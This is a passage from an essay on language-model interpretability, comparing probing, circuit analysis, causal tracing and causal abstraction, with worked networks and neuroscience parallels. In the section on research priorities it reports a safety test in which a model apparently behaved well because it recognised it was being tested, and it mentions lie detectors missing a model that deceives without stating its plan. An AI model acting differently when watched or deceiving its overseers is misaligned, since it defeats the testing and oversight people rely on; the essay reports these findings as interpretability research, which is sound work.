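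The charge of narrowness is harder to answer. A well-known 2022 circuit study examined how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Its circuit had more than two dozen attention heads and left the MLPs unexplained. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao reports that his team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels (a single head in the 2022 circuit has 64 channels). Gao acknowledges that the comparison is not quite fair, because his team trained new models from scratch to be easier to interpret. The related charge that researchers must specify the algorithm beforehand doesn't apply to automated searches, although someone still has to choose the behaviour.

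Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether finding the location of a fact helps to change it. They used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. The researcher adds noise to the word "Paris" in "Paris is located in", so that the model no longer predicts "France", and then restores the original activations at a few neighbouring layers. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that returns:

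effect = (p_restored − p_noised) / (p_original − p_noised)

A large effect suggests that those layers carry the fact. Hase and colleagues then used ROME, a method that edits the weights of one MLP layer, to make the model give a false answer. If tracing shows where to edit, edits should work better at layers with larger effects. They compared effect size with edit success for 652 facts that GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, completed correctly.

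At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between tracing effect and success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. This is partly because ROME succeeded so often at every layer tested except the last that there was little left for tracing to explain. But across several editing methods and goals, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

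Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, so an edit at one layer can override what the model has built up at others. In their view, tracing shows where activations carry a fact, which is a different question from where best to intervene. This defence of tracing resembles the complementarist's defence of probing, and it carries the same risk. If we take every failed prediction to show only that the two methods address different questions, no result could ever count against either. Stating the question precisely before using one method to check the other, as Hase and colleagues recommend, would reduce this risk.

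The criticism therefore still applies to the inference from "this layer matters" to "edit this layer". It also weakens the common argument that a successful edit proves researchers found the right place. It applies less to a circuit analysis that describes each operation, because causal tracing provides only locations. Vilas and colleagues suspect that such a description would have led to better edits, but nobody in this exchange tested that.

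### Competition for research effort

Two methods can compete for researchers' time even if their findings are compatible. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in late 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team explained why it had given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. Progress had been disappointing, and most existing techniques worked poorly on large models that reason at length and act in complex environments. The results of interventions are also hard to interpret, because when researchers disable one component, others compensate. The team now recommends choosing a concrete task and trying the simplest methods first, including prompts and probes.

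Their main example is a 2025 safety test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour, apparently because it recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had found the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, without circuit analysis, and it worked better than directions from sparse autoencoders. Rob Wiblin, summarising a July 2025 interview with Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, gave a similar lesson under the heading "Probes beat fancy techniques".

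This argument is about priorities and favours probes over circuits only indirectly, because sparse autoencoders, which did worse in the Sonnet example, are also a way of studying representations. Google DeepMind's team also calls complete reverse engineering "one bet among several" and doesn't want that work to stop. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, calls the team's pragmatic approach appealing but "quietly broken".

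Gao defends the more ambitious programme by arguing that understanding a mechanism helps researchers distinguish hypotheses that predict the same behaviour and foresee when a method will stop working. He admits that every existing interpretability technique scores zero on the strictest available measures. One commenter replied that full understanding is unattainable because no person could hold all the detail in mind, but still wanted such research to continue. Stanford's *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* also describes a practical benefit, crediting the discovery of induction heads with helping researchers design better language models of another type.

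Whether a probe is enough for detection depends on how much conditions will change. According to Williams and colleagues, the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that published probes for the truth of a statement generalised poorly. Later researchers responded with new datasets and with interventions to check that the model used what the probes had found. DeepMind's team similarly warns that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", would score perfectly on a test made of such cases but miss a model that deceived people without stating its plan.

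## Causal abstraction as a single test for information that is encoded and used

A third position is that an algorithmic explanation already contains a representational one. For example, one hypothesis is that a model computes the subject's number, stores it at "cabinet", and uses it to choose the verb form. This hypothesis describes a series of steps and identifies which property the model represents, where, and how that property affects later steps. If experiments confirmed all of it, a separate study of representation could add little about number at "cabinet".

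Testing such a hypothesis requires a precise account of when an algorithm correctly describes a network, which the theory of causal abstraction provides. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applies the theory to language models and argues that confirming an algorithm shows both what a set of activations encodes and what role those activations play. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) places this kind of explanation at Marr's algorithmic level. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) concludes that what an internal state represents depends on which algorithm the system carries out.

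### A task and a causal model of it

The example is the hierarchical equality task, which psychologists use to test abstract reasoning. A participant sees two pairs of objects and has to say yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and no if they match in only one. Two circles followed by two stars get a yes, as do a circle and a square followed by a star and a moon. Two circles followed by a star and a moon get a no. Chimpanzees and two-year-old children can do the task with some help from symbols, but pigeons have not shown that they can.

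The obvious algorithm judges each pair and then compares the judgements. If we write the four objects as A₁ to A₄, each either 0 or 1, and let square brackets stand for 1 when the statement inside them is true and 0 when it is false, the algorithm is:

B₁ = [A₁ = A₂]

B₂ = [A₃ = A₄]

C = [B₁ = B₂]

This is a causal model, which consists of variables and mechanisms. Each variable has a range of possible values, and its mechanism computes its value from the values of other variables. On the input (1, 1, 1, 1), B₁ and B₂ are both 1, so C is 1 and the answer is yes.

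An intervention fixes a variable at a chosen value and cuts it off from whatever normally determines it. If we set B₂ to 0 on the same input, C becomes 0, even though A₃ and A₄ are still equal. A neural network is also a causal model, in which the variables are the activations and the mechanisms are the formulas that compute each activation from earlier ones.

### When an algorithm is an abstraction of a network

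To compare the algorithm with a network, a researcher needs an alignment map. For each variable X in the high-level model H, the map specifies a set of activations Π_X in the network L and a function π_X that translates their values into values of X. The sets cannot overlap, but the map can leave some activations out.

H is a constructive abstraction of L if the following holds for every intervention i that the map can translate:

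τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L_i is the network under the intervention, and Run gives the final values of all the variables. The function τ uses the functions π_X to translate the network's values into high-level ones, and ω translates the intervention. On the left, the researcher intervenes on the network, runs it, and translates the outcome. On the right, the researcher translates the intervention, applies it to the high-level model, and runs that model. Both sides must give the same values. Giving a model an input counts as an intervention on its input variables, so the definition also covers ordinary behaviour.

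In practice, researchers test this with interchange interventions. They choose a base input b and a source input s, and set a variable to the value it has on the source while the rest of the model processes the base:

- In the high-level model: H with X ← X(s), run on b
- In the network: L with Π_X ← Π_X(s), run on b

The network half is activation patching. What causal abstraction adds is the high-level half, which predicts the answer that the patched network should give. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these predictions that come true:

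IIA = (number of pairs (b, s) on which the two answers agree) / (number of pairs tested)

If the source were always the same as the base, the score would only measure how often the network and the algorithm agree on ordinary inputs. Using sources that differ from the base tests the steps between input and output. The score is useful because trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, and it shows how close they come.

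### The equality network worked by hand

Geiger, Harding and Icard give a network small enough to check on paper. It has four inputs, two layers of four units, and one output. Each unit applies the function ReLU(n) = max(0, n), which turns negative numbers into 0. The first layer is:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

With inputs of 0 and 1, h₁ and h₂ are both 0 if the first pair matches, and exactly one of them is 1 if it doesn't. The same goes for h₃ and h₄ and the second pair. Let d₁ = h₁ + h₂ and d₂ = h₃ + h₄, so that each d is 0 for a matching pair and 1 for a mismatched one. The second layer is:

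g₁ = ReLU(d₁ − d₂), g₂ = ReLU(d₂ − d₁), g₃ = d₁, g₄ = d₂

The output weights are 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99:

y = ReLU(g₁ + g₂ − 0.99g₃ − 0.99g₄)

An output of 0 means that the pairs are alike, and a positive output means that they are not.

| First pair | Second pair | d₁ | d₂ | Sum before the last ReLU | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Alike |
| Same | Different | 0 | 1 | 1 − 0.99 | 0.01 | Not alike |
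| Different | Same | 1 | 0 | 1 − 0.99 | 0.01 | Not alike |
| Different | Different | 1 | 1 | −1.98 | 0 | Alike |

The network therefore solves the task. To test whether it uses the algorithm above, the researchers align B₁ with h₁ and h₂, B₂ with h₃ and h₄, and C with y, leaving out the second layer. Under this map, a pair counts as the same if its two units are equal.

Now take (1, 1, 1, 1) as the base and (1, 1, 1, 0) as the source:

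1. On the base, all four first-layer units are 0, and so is y. The answer is "alike".
2. On the source, h₃ is 1 and h₄ is 0, because the second pair differs.
3. Run the base again, but set h₃ and h₄ to 1 and 0. Then d₁ = 0 and d₂ = 1, which gives g₂ = 1, g₄ = 1 and y = 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. The answer changes to "not alike".
4. In the high-level model, B₂ is 0 on the source. Setting B₂ to 0 on the base changes C from 1 to 0, so the two models agree.

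The 16 possible inputs give 256 ways to choose a base and a source. The prediction for B₂ is correct for all 256, because the second pair affects the output only through h₃ and h₄.

### Copies that a probe can read and the network ignores

Suppose someone adds two units, c₃ and c₄, with the same incoming weights as h₃ and h₄ but no outgoing connections. A linear probe on the copies could be:

p(second pair same) = σ(5 − 10c₃ − 10c₄)

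This gives a probability above 99% when both copies are 0, and below 1% when one of them is 1. The probe is right on every input, and it would be equally accurate on the original units.

Swapping the copies does not change the output. With the same base and source as before, y stays at 0, although the high-level model predicts "not alike". The output matches the prediction only when the second pairs of the base and the source are both same or both different, because the high-level model then predicts no change. This happens in 128 of the 256 cases, so the copies have an interchange intervention accuracy of 50%, compared with 100% for the originals. If we count only the cases in which the answer should change, as Geiger, Lu and colleagues did in part of their work, the copies score 0%.

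The 2021 paper has a similar example, in which a network adds three numbers. One unit holds the sum of the first two and another holds the third, so a probe can read both perfectly. But the output depends only on a separate unit that adds all three numbers. The paper also reports results from a version of BERT trained to judge the logical relation between two sentences. Probes found the relation between the sentences' object phrases at nearly every location tested, but swaps had the predicted effect at only a few.

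### What the test demands beyond a probe and an ablation

A high-level variable passes the test perfectly only if the network both encodes and uses it. To see why it must be encoded, suppose that two sources give the variable different values but produce identical aligned activations, and that for some base input these two values should lead to different answers. The patched network will give the same answer with either source, so at least one prediction will fail. The activations must therefore differ wherever a difference in the variable matters to the answer, and this makes the variable decodable by the alignment map. The copies show why it must also be used.

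Probing a group of units and then ablating it can wrongly suggest that the network uses the information the probe reads. Consider the group of units h₁, h₂, c₃ and c₄. A probe can read B₂, the relation in the second pair, perfectly from the copies in this group. Setting the whole group to 0 makes the network treat the first pair as matching, and its accuracy on the task falls from 100% to 50%. This drop occurs because the ablation destroys information about the first pair, so it isn't evidence that the network uses the copies. If we test the group as the location of B₂, its interchange intervention accuracy is 50%, because a swap replaces the first pair's relation instead of the second's.

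A more careful ablation would erase only the information the probe had found, as in amnesic probing. Erasing the copies would then correctly make no difference. But even a well-aimed ablation provides less information than an interchange. Setting h₃ and h₄ to 0 cuts the network's accuracy to 50%, and so does setting h₁ and h₂ to 0, although the units do different jobs. In the terms of Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, the high-level model behind an ablation represents whether a concept has been removed, but has no variable for the values the concept can take.

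The worked network also supports the objection to ablating with average values. Over the 16 inputs, h₃ and h₄ each average 0.25. Setting both to this average makes the network behave as though the second pair always differed. If the first pair matches, for example, y is 0.5 − 0.495 = 0.005, which means "not alike". But the two units are now equal, so the alignment map translates their values as "the second pair is the same". No input produces this state, so the map should not be applied to it. Interchange interventions avoid the problem for the aligned units, although a swap can still combine their values with other activations in a way that no single input would.

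To pass the test, a component must carry a variable's value, and replacing that value with another must change the network's answer as the algorithm predicts, across many base and source inputs. A low score is harder to interpret because if a network computed B₂ twice and relied on both results, swapping only one could have little effect.

### Distributed alignment search

Because trained networks seldom give each variable its own neurons, swapping whole neurons can miss an algorithm that is there. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that computes "p and q". Its two hidden units are:

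h₁ = cos(20°)·p − sin(20°)·q

h₂ = sin(20°)·p + cos(20°)·q

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is above 0. This happens only when p and q are both 1, so its output is always correct.

Suppose we align p with h₁ and q with h₂, and choose p = 0, q = 1 as the base and p = 1, q = 1 as the source. Replacing p with its source value should make the answer true. But h₁ rises only from −0.34 to 0.60 while h₂ stays at 0.94, so the total is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26. The answer is still false because each unit contains a mixture of p and q.

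The hidden units are simply the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so we can rotate them back:

r₁ = cos(20°)·h₁ + sin(20°)·h₂ = p

r₂ = −sin(20°)·h₁ + cos(20°)·h₂ = q

Replacing r₁ with its value from the source and undoing the rotation gives h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28. The total is about 0.08 and the answer is true, as predicted. The network already had the right structure, but along different axes from the neurons. Rotating the activation space loses no information, because the rotation can be reversed exactly. It only changes which directions count as separate coordinates.

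In a real network nobody knows the right rotation beforehand. Distributed alignment search finds one by training:

1. Write down a high-level model. Choose a layer of the network and the number of dimensions to assign to each variable.
2. Collect pairs of base and source inputs, and use the high-level model to work out the correct answer after each interchange.
3. Start with an arbitrary rotation. Run the network on both inputs, rotate the two activation vectors, and replace the chosen coordinates of the base with those of the source. Then rotate back and let the network finish.
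4. Measure how far the network's output is from the correct answer, and adjust the rotation slightly to reduce the error. The network itself does not change.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 over many pairs, then calculate the interchange intervention accuracy.

Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, write the swap in step 3 as a single formula:

h_new = P·h_source + (I − P)·h_base

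P keeps the part of a vector that lies in the chosen subspace, and I − P keeps the rest. A linear probe learns directions that predict a label, while distributed alignment search learns directions that change the network's answer in the right way when swapped.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues applied the method to networks that they had trained on hierarchical equality, with random vectors as the objects. The networks solved the task even for objects they had not seen in training. In the first layer, the best rotation gave an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% for the algorithm with both B₁ and B₂. A search over groups of whole neurons reached only 60%, and the neuron-by-neuron alignment closest to the learned rotation reached 73%. These scores come from the pairs used to train the rotation and are the best of three attempts, so they may be somewhat inflated. The researchers therefore also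 tried the method on untrained networks. Accuracy stayed at chance in small networks but rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input, since it then contained more random structure to exploit.

They also checked whether the subspace for "first pair same" contained a smaller subspace for the identity of the first object. It did not, as accuracy stayed at about 50%. The network had evidently computed the relation and not just stored the objects' identities. They also tested BERT, however, after training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another, as "someone in a car" follows from "someone in a taxi". One subspace passed the test perfectly for whether the first word implies the second, but it split almost perfectly into two parts that held the identities of the two words.

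This limits what "encoded" means here. Swapping both words also swaps the relation between them, so a layer that stores only the values needed to compute a variable can pass the test for the variable itself. In the worked network, swapping x₃ and x₄ would have the same effect as swapping h₃ and h₄. Only the further search inside the subspace shows whether the network has already computed the variable.

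More flexible maps create a similar difficulty. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit that computes E₁ = [A₁ = A₂], computes the answer to the whole task directly as E₂, and outputs E₂. None of its variables represents whether the second pair matches, but [E₁ = E₂] always has the same value as B₂. A non-linear map can therefore recode E₁ and E₂ as B₁ and B₂, and interventions on the recoded variables then have exactly the predicted effects. They accept that this circuit implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, but doubt that the algorithm explains it well. If any map is allowed, almost any network that solves a task can count as implementing almost any algorithm that solves it.

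### Harding's conditions and the role of causes

In 2023 Harding had proposed three conditions for saying that an internal state represents a property in the context of a task:

- **Information.** The state carries information about the property.
- **Use.** The system uses that information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation.** The state could represent the property wrongly.

B₂ meets all three conditions in the high-level model. Its value matches the relation between the second pair of objects, and the model needs that value to get the right answer. If someone sets B₂ to 0 when the objects are the same, B₂ misrepresents them, which makes the answer wrong. The copies c₃ and c₄ meet only the first condition.

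Geiger, Harding and Icard then argue that content depends on causal role. They assume that the inputs and outputs already have meaning, for example that A₃ and A₄ stand for two faces and C for yes or no. B₂ represents "these two faces have the same expression" because it results from comparing A₃ and A₄ and is a cause of C. Activations that play the same causal role in a network inherit the same content, but which activations play that role depends on which algorithm the network implements. If so, determining what the network represents requires determining, at least in part, how it works.

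This is the strongest reason to think that algorithmic explanation contains representational explanation, but it depends on a contested view of meaning. Some philosophers hold that computation already requires representation. If they are right, an independent theory of content would have to come first and would help to decide which algorithms a system implements. Geiger and colleagues discuss this option without ruling it out, and they don't claim that causal role accounts for everything about content. Researchers don't need to settle this debate to accept that information the network ignores cannot explain its behaviour, whether or not we call it a representation.

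The third condition is the hardest to fit into the test. Suppose that damage leaves h₃ stuck at 0 in the worked network. When the second pair is (1, 0), both of its units are 0, as they are for a matching pair, and the network gives the wrong answer. This would naturally be described as the network misrepresenting the pair as matching. The original algorithm now has an interchange intervention accuracy of 75%, because its prediction fails whenever the source's second pair is (1, 0). But we can replace B₂ with a variable that is 0 only when the second pair is (0, 1). This odd algorithm scores 100%, and under it the network makes no internal mistake.

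So whether the damaged network misrepresents anything depends on whether we prefer the first algorithm despite its lower score. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest we could prefer it because it is simpler and may predict more, and because a larger system containing the network might treat the wrong answers as errors to correct. These reasons are sensible, but they come from outside the test. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts almost the same information condition and a condition much like use, but drops misrepresentation. It argues that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing on their own, so a test for representation doesn't need to allow for error.

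### How much of an algorithm the test checks

Muratore and Mathis point out that interchange intervention accuracy depends only on the high-level model's answer under an intervention, not on how it computes that answer. They therefore replace the high-level model's algorithm with a list of possible answers and a rule for which one a swap should produce. In one of their examples, a network answers a multiple-choice question about the colour of coconuts. The options are labelled X, C, P and A, and the right one, brown, is second. If a subspace carries the position of the right option, swapping it in from a question whose fourth option is right should change the answer from C to A. This test doesn't require specifying how the network found the right option.

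This makes the test stronger evidence about a variable than about a complete algorithm. A successful swap in the coconut example shows that the subspace carries the position and that later layers act on it, but the search that produced the position could have worked in many ways. Testing more variables, separately and together, narrows the possibilities. For hierarchical equality, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues built a larger network by hand and swapped each intermediate variable alone, and both at once from two different sources. Every swap had the effect that the algorithm predicts.

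The same paper describes probing and circuit analysis in terms of causal abstraction. A linear probe identifies a set of directions that might carry a variable, and interchange interventions can test whether they do. In a basic circuit analysis, researchers cut every connection outside the circuit and check that the behaviour survives. The high-level model for this has only three variables: the input, the output, and a switch for whether the other connections are cut. None of these represents what any part of the circuit carries, so the circuit becomes an algorithmic explanation in the sense of Geiger and colleagues only when researchers assign variables to its parts and test those assignments.

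## Whether Marr's scheme separates representation from algorithm

Marr's second level covers both representation and algorithm, so calling probing "representational" and circuit analysis "algorithmic" divides one of his levels in two. Davies and Khakzar do this openly. Other researchers place circuits at the implementation level, which could give each method its own level, but they disagree about what belongs at each level.

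### Why representation and algorithm share a level

Marr defined a representation as a formal system that makes certain information explicit, together with a specification of how it does so. Making some information explicit obscures other information. Decimal numerals, for example, obscure powers of 2.

The information a representation makes explicit determines which operations are easy. To multiply 37 by 25 in decimal, one works out single-digit products, shifts them according to place value, and adds. This procedure doesn't work on the Roman numerals XXXVII and XXV. Calculator designers face the same issue, because binary suits electronics but people type and read decimal. They can convert the numbers to binary, calculate, and convert back, or calculate in decimal with less efficient circuitry. Either way, they choose the representation and the procedure together.

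Marr added that even a fixed representation usually allows several algorithms. A machine that stores numbers in binary, for example, could add the columns one after another or work out all the carries at once. The representation narrows the choice of algorithm but doesn't determine it, so researchers still have to identify both.

Evidence often bears on both representation and algorithm. Ku and colleagues describe experiments on models that take images and text. These models easily find an object with a unique feature, but when only a combination of features sets the object apart, they do worse as the number of other objects grows. They also make errors like reporting a red circle after seeing a red square and a blue circle. Ku and colleagues infer that the models represent objects through shared features, such as colour and shape, and process many objects in parallel. The explanation needs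 both the shared features and the parallel processing, because processing one object at a time would reduce the confusion even if the features were shared.

Marr wrote mainly about how a process represents its input and output, whereas probes usually examine intermediate states. But he also described a process as a mapping from one representation to another, and a long computation can consist of several such mappings. The subject's number at "cabinet" would then be the output of the steps that find the subject and the input to the steps that choose the verb. Davies and Khakzar describe causal abstraction in similar terms, with representations as the nodes of a graph and operations as its edges, so specifying an operation requires saying which representations it connects.

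### Where researchers place the methods

Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, argue that careful experiments with prompts are a science of model behaviour. They consider prompting strongest at the computational level and mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, strongest at the implementation level. The two meet at the algorithmic level. Their placement is one of at least five:

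| Source | Probing and other work on representations | Circuit analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Davies and Khakzar | Representation and algorithm | Representation and algorithm |
| He and colleagues | Mostly representation and algorithm | Implementation |
| Vilas and colleagues | Implementation, if it only locates features | Implementation, if it only locates components |
| Ku and colleagues | Implementation | Implementation |
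| Holtzman and Tan | Mainly implementation | Mainly implementation |

Only He and colleagues put the two methods on different levels, and they don't do so consistently. They discuss probes at the second level, but they also cite probing results, including the BERT pipeline, as evidence of what each layer does, which they count as a question of implementation. The interchange interventions in the 2021 paper by Geiger, Lu and colleagues swap representations between inputs to find the parts of a known algorithm in a network. He and colleagues cite that paper at the second level for finding the algorithm's parts and at the implementation level for swapping representations.

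Holtzman and Tan have a similar difficulty. They cite the reverse engineering of small transformers that do modular addition as a success at the implementation level, but the researchers who did that work recovered the algorithm.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "implementation". Marr used it to mean physical realisation, which for a language model would be the chips. The same trained model can run on different chips without changing its attention heads. In this strict sense, a circuit of attention heads belongs to the second level, because it describes the computation that the chips carry out. Davies and Khakzar, however, allow an implementation to be in software, and Vilas and colleagues call a network a "virtual substrate". In this wider sense, the heads can count as the implementation of a more abstract algorithm.

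Vilas and colleagues treat neurons, circuits and modules as finer and coarser descriptions within the implementation level, and regard the choice among them as independent of the choice between levels of explanation. A coarse description is therefore not automatically an algorithmic one. On this view, a map of the attention heads that matter for a behaviour stays at the implementation level, whether a person or an automated search produced it, until researchers add what each head does and the order in which the heads act.

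### Whether networks have separate algorithms and implementations

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that a record of every calculation a network performs on an input is a trivial explanation of its output. The record is a formal proof that the network f gives the output y for the input x, but it is too long and offers too little insight to be a good explanation. The paper places this record at the implementation level. Davies and Khakzar discuss a trivial description that treats the same calculations as the algorithm, so the calculations alone do not determine which level they belong to.

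Ku et al. think that the line between algorithm and implementation is blurred in neural networks generally, and that some explanations will cross it. With ordinary software, a programmer writes an algorithm and a compiler turns it into machine instructions. Training a network produces only weights, so there is no separately written algorithm to compare them with. He et al. suggest another reason. Brains contain many kinds of cells and chemical processes, which offer many ways to implement the same algorithm. An artificial neuron just adds up weighted inputs and applies a non-linear function, so a description of the algorithm leaves out less physical detail.

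The psychologist James McClelland and colleagues, who use neural networks as models of the mind, raised a more radical doubt in 2010. Ku and colleagues report that McClelland's group argued that many aspects of human behaviour may have no functional explanation. If the same is true of language models, some of their behaviours will have no tidy algorithm behind them, and researchers will be able to describe only how the weights produce them. Low interchange intervention accuracy would be consistent with this possibility, but also with a wrong guess about the algorithm.

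Love (2015), in *The Algorithmic Level Is the Bridge Between Computation and Brain*, uses research on how people learn categories to question Marr's levels. One theory holds that people compare a new item with remembered examples, and another that they compare it with an abstract summary of the category. Both theories predicted people's choices in a classic experiment very well, and psychologists argued over them for decades. Mack, Preston and Love then compared changes in each model's internal state with changes in people's brain activity during the task, and found that the model that stored examples matched better.

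Love writes that this method removes the separation between algorithm and implementation, and that one could conclude that the levels have outlived their usefulness. The experiment supports a weaker conclusion, because it used a brain measurement to answer a question that was still about algorithms, namely which of two to choose. Marr thought recordings from neurons could help identify representations, although he urged extreme caution about such inferences. Love still sees some value in the levels, because they make researchers aware of what they are trying to contribute.

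### Other ways to divide the levels

Allen Newell and John Anderson, two founders of cognitive modelling, suggested splitting the algorithmic level into the algorithm and the cognitive architecture that runs it. In a transformer, the architecture would include attention and the residual stream, and induction would be an algorithm the model learned to run on them. The distinction is useful because an architecture's limits on information flow apply to every algorithm the model could learn.

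*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) proposes a framework for assessing whether AI systems are conscious. It splits the implementation level into three, which cover a system's intrinsic causal structure, the functions of an organism, and the organism's coupling with its environment. Neither revision puts representation and algorithm on separate levels.

The boundary between the top two levels can also move. He and colleagues give the example of image-recognition networks that, unlike people, rely more on texture than on shape. One could say that people and networks solve the same problem, recognising objects, with different algorithms, or that the networks solve a different problem, recognising objects by texture. He and colleagues think either description may be justified.

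Mechanist philosophers explain a system through its parts, what the parts do, and how they work together. Some deny that the computational level is separate from this kind of explanation. Bechtel and Shagrir report that Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver described computational and algorithmic accounts as incomplete sketches of a mechanism, which later research fills in. "The model matches the verb to the subject" would be a rough sketch. "It stores the subject's number at 'cabinet'" would add some detail, and an account of the neurons and attention heads would add more. Probing and circuit analysis would then contribute to a single mechanistic explanation, without belonging to separate levels.

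Williams and colleagues point out that mechanisms have levels of organisation too, since the parts of a mechanism can be mechanisms themselves. They see no reason to treat the lowest level as more real or more truly mechanistic, so the most detailed account isn't always the best. They also question the common assumption that a network has one correct decomposition into parts, whatever someone wants to explain. If they are right, we can't say whether the neuron, the feature or the attention head is the true unit of a network without saying what the explanation is for.

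### The case for keeping three levels

Bechtel and Shagrir reply that each level contributes something that the others leave out. They defend the computational level with the neural integrator, a system in the brainstem that helps to move the eyes to the right position. It receives signals for the eyes' velocity and produces signals for their position. If the eyes turn at 100 degrees per second for 0.05 seconds, for example, their position changes by 5 degrees. In general:

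change in position = ∫ velocity dt

A complete description of the neurons could show that they compute this integral, but not why an integral is the right thing to compute. It is right because the position of a real eye is the integral of its velocity, which is a fact about the eye rather than the neurons. The computational level is therefore more than a sketch of the mechanism.

For the second level, Bechtel and Shagrir point to design principles, which are patterns of organisation that produce the same result in different materials. In one such pattern, two components inhibit each other. Computer models of gene regulation show that this can act as a switch that needs a strong input to turn on and then stays on until the input has fallen much lower. The switch works for a broad range of settings, and the pattern doesn't specify what the two components are. Without such principles, scientists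 would have to simulate every system in full to learn what it does, which would be like explaining a network with a record of all its calculations.

The induction circuit is a good candidate for a design principle. "Find an earlier occurrence of this token and copy what followed it" can describe many models, even if the heads responsible are in different layers. So a description at Marr's second level can give information that a list of heads doesn't, even when the boundary between the levels is vague.

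Bechtel and Shagrir defend Marr's second level as a whole. They say that it shows how a mechanism encodes information and how its organisation produces the phenomenon, but they don't argue that the encoding and the organisation are separate contributions. Their argument therefore supports the three levels but not a division between probing and circuit analysis.

### Levels as kinds of question

Someone could object that the table above addresses the wrong issue, because levels are kinds of question and not places in a network. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) describes them as levels at which researchers can ask questions and adds that using a particular formalism need not commit anyone to a level. The same is plausibly true of using a particular method.

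The attention head in the Pythia-1b agreement circuit is a good test case. At the computational level, English grammar explains why the verb should depend on the subject and not on the nearest noun. The head carries the subject's number and later neurons use it to choose a verb form, and both facts belong to the second level. The implementation level concerns which weights in Pythia-1b make this happen. All three levels apply to the same head, so we need not assign it to one of them. This also makes sense of the advice from He and colleagues that each study should state the level of its main claim.

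But if levels apply to questions, a method has no level until we know what question someone is using it to answer. So on this reply, we can no longer pair probing with one level and circuit analysis with another. The reply also puts "what does the head carry?" and "what do later neurons do with it?" on the same level, though the difference between these questions may still be enough for the complementary view.

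Some answers are also hard to place. Consider four claims about induction, from the most general to the most specific:

1. The system continues repeated sequences.
2. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed.
3. One attention head records each token's predecessor, and a head in a later layer searches those records.
4. A particular head in layer 5 does the searching.

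The first describes the problem, and the second could describe a person working with pencil and paper. The third could be true of many transformers but not of an LSTM without attention heads, so it could reasonably be called either an algorithm or an implementation. The fourth is true of at most one model. Geiger and colleagues also treat generality as important to explanation, and stress that their equality algorithm is meant to work for any instance of the task. Generality comes in degrees, so it can help rank explanations without dividing them into exactly three levels.

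### What remains of the complementary view

Even without the labels, an explanation must cover both what a network represents and what it does with those representations, and answering either question limits the possible answers to the other. Marr's reason for putting representation and algorithm at the same level strengthens both claims.

Because representation and algorithm are linked, a claim about one can conflict with a claim about the other. Suppose one researcher concludes from a probe that a network adds in decimal, while another concludes from a circuit analysis that it carries whenever a column exceeds 1, as in binary. They have answered different questions, but they can't both be right about the same addition. Marr wrote that the choice of algorithm often depends "rather critically" on the representation, so if both methods describe his second level, we should expect their results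 to conflict whenever one of them is wrong. Such conflicts would seem unlikely if we placed probing and circuit analysis on separate levels, which Marr thought were only loosely related.

Pairing probing with representation and circuit analysis with algorithm is accurate only as a rough description of how researchers tend to use the two methods. Marr's scheme gives no reason to think that whatever a probe can decode is a representation in his sense, one that the network's own algorithm operates on. It also gives no reason to think that a set of important components amounts to an algorithm. Both claims need experimental support in each case.

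## How neuroscience separated decoding from use

Decades before anyone probed a language model, neuroscientists had to distinguish the information a brain contains from the information it uses. Their best-known way of doing so comes from experiments on how monkeys see motion.

### Motion perception in monkeys

More than 90% of the neurons in MT, a small area of the visual cortex, respond most strongly to motion in a particular direction. Neurons with the same preferred direction sit together in columns, and that direction shifts in an orderly way from one column to the next. *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes three sets of experiments on whether monkeys rely on these neurons to judge the direction of motion.

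In the task, a monkey watched a patch of dots. Some of the dots moved together in one of two opposite directions, while the rest appeared at random places. The monkey then looked at one of two lights to report the direction, and got a drink if it chose correctly. The researchers made the task harder by reducing the share of dots that moved together. The monkey's threshold was the share at which it answered correctly 82% of the time.

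The researchers first injected a toxin into a small part of MT on one side of the brain. The next day, the monkey's threshold was three to eight times higher in the half of its visual field opposite the injection and unchanged in the other half. In the affected half, it could still judge the orientation of a faint, stationary pattern as well as before, so the damage had specifically impaired motion vision. But this didn't show what MT contributes. Newsome and colleagues point out that MT might only supply a general drive to another area that holds the signals needed to judge direction.

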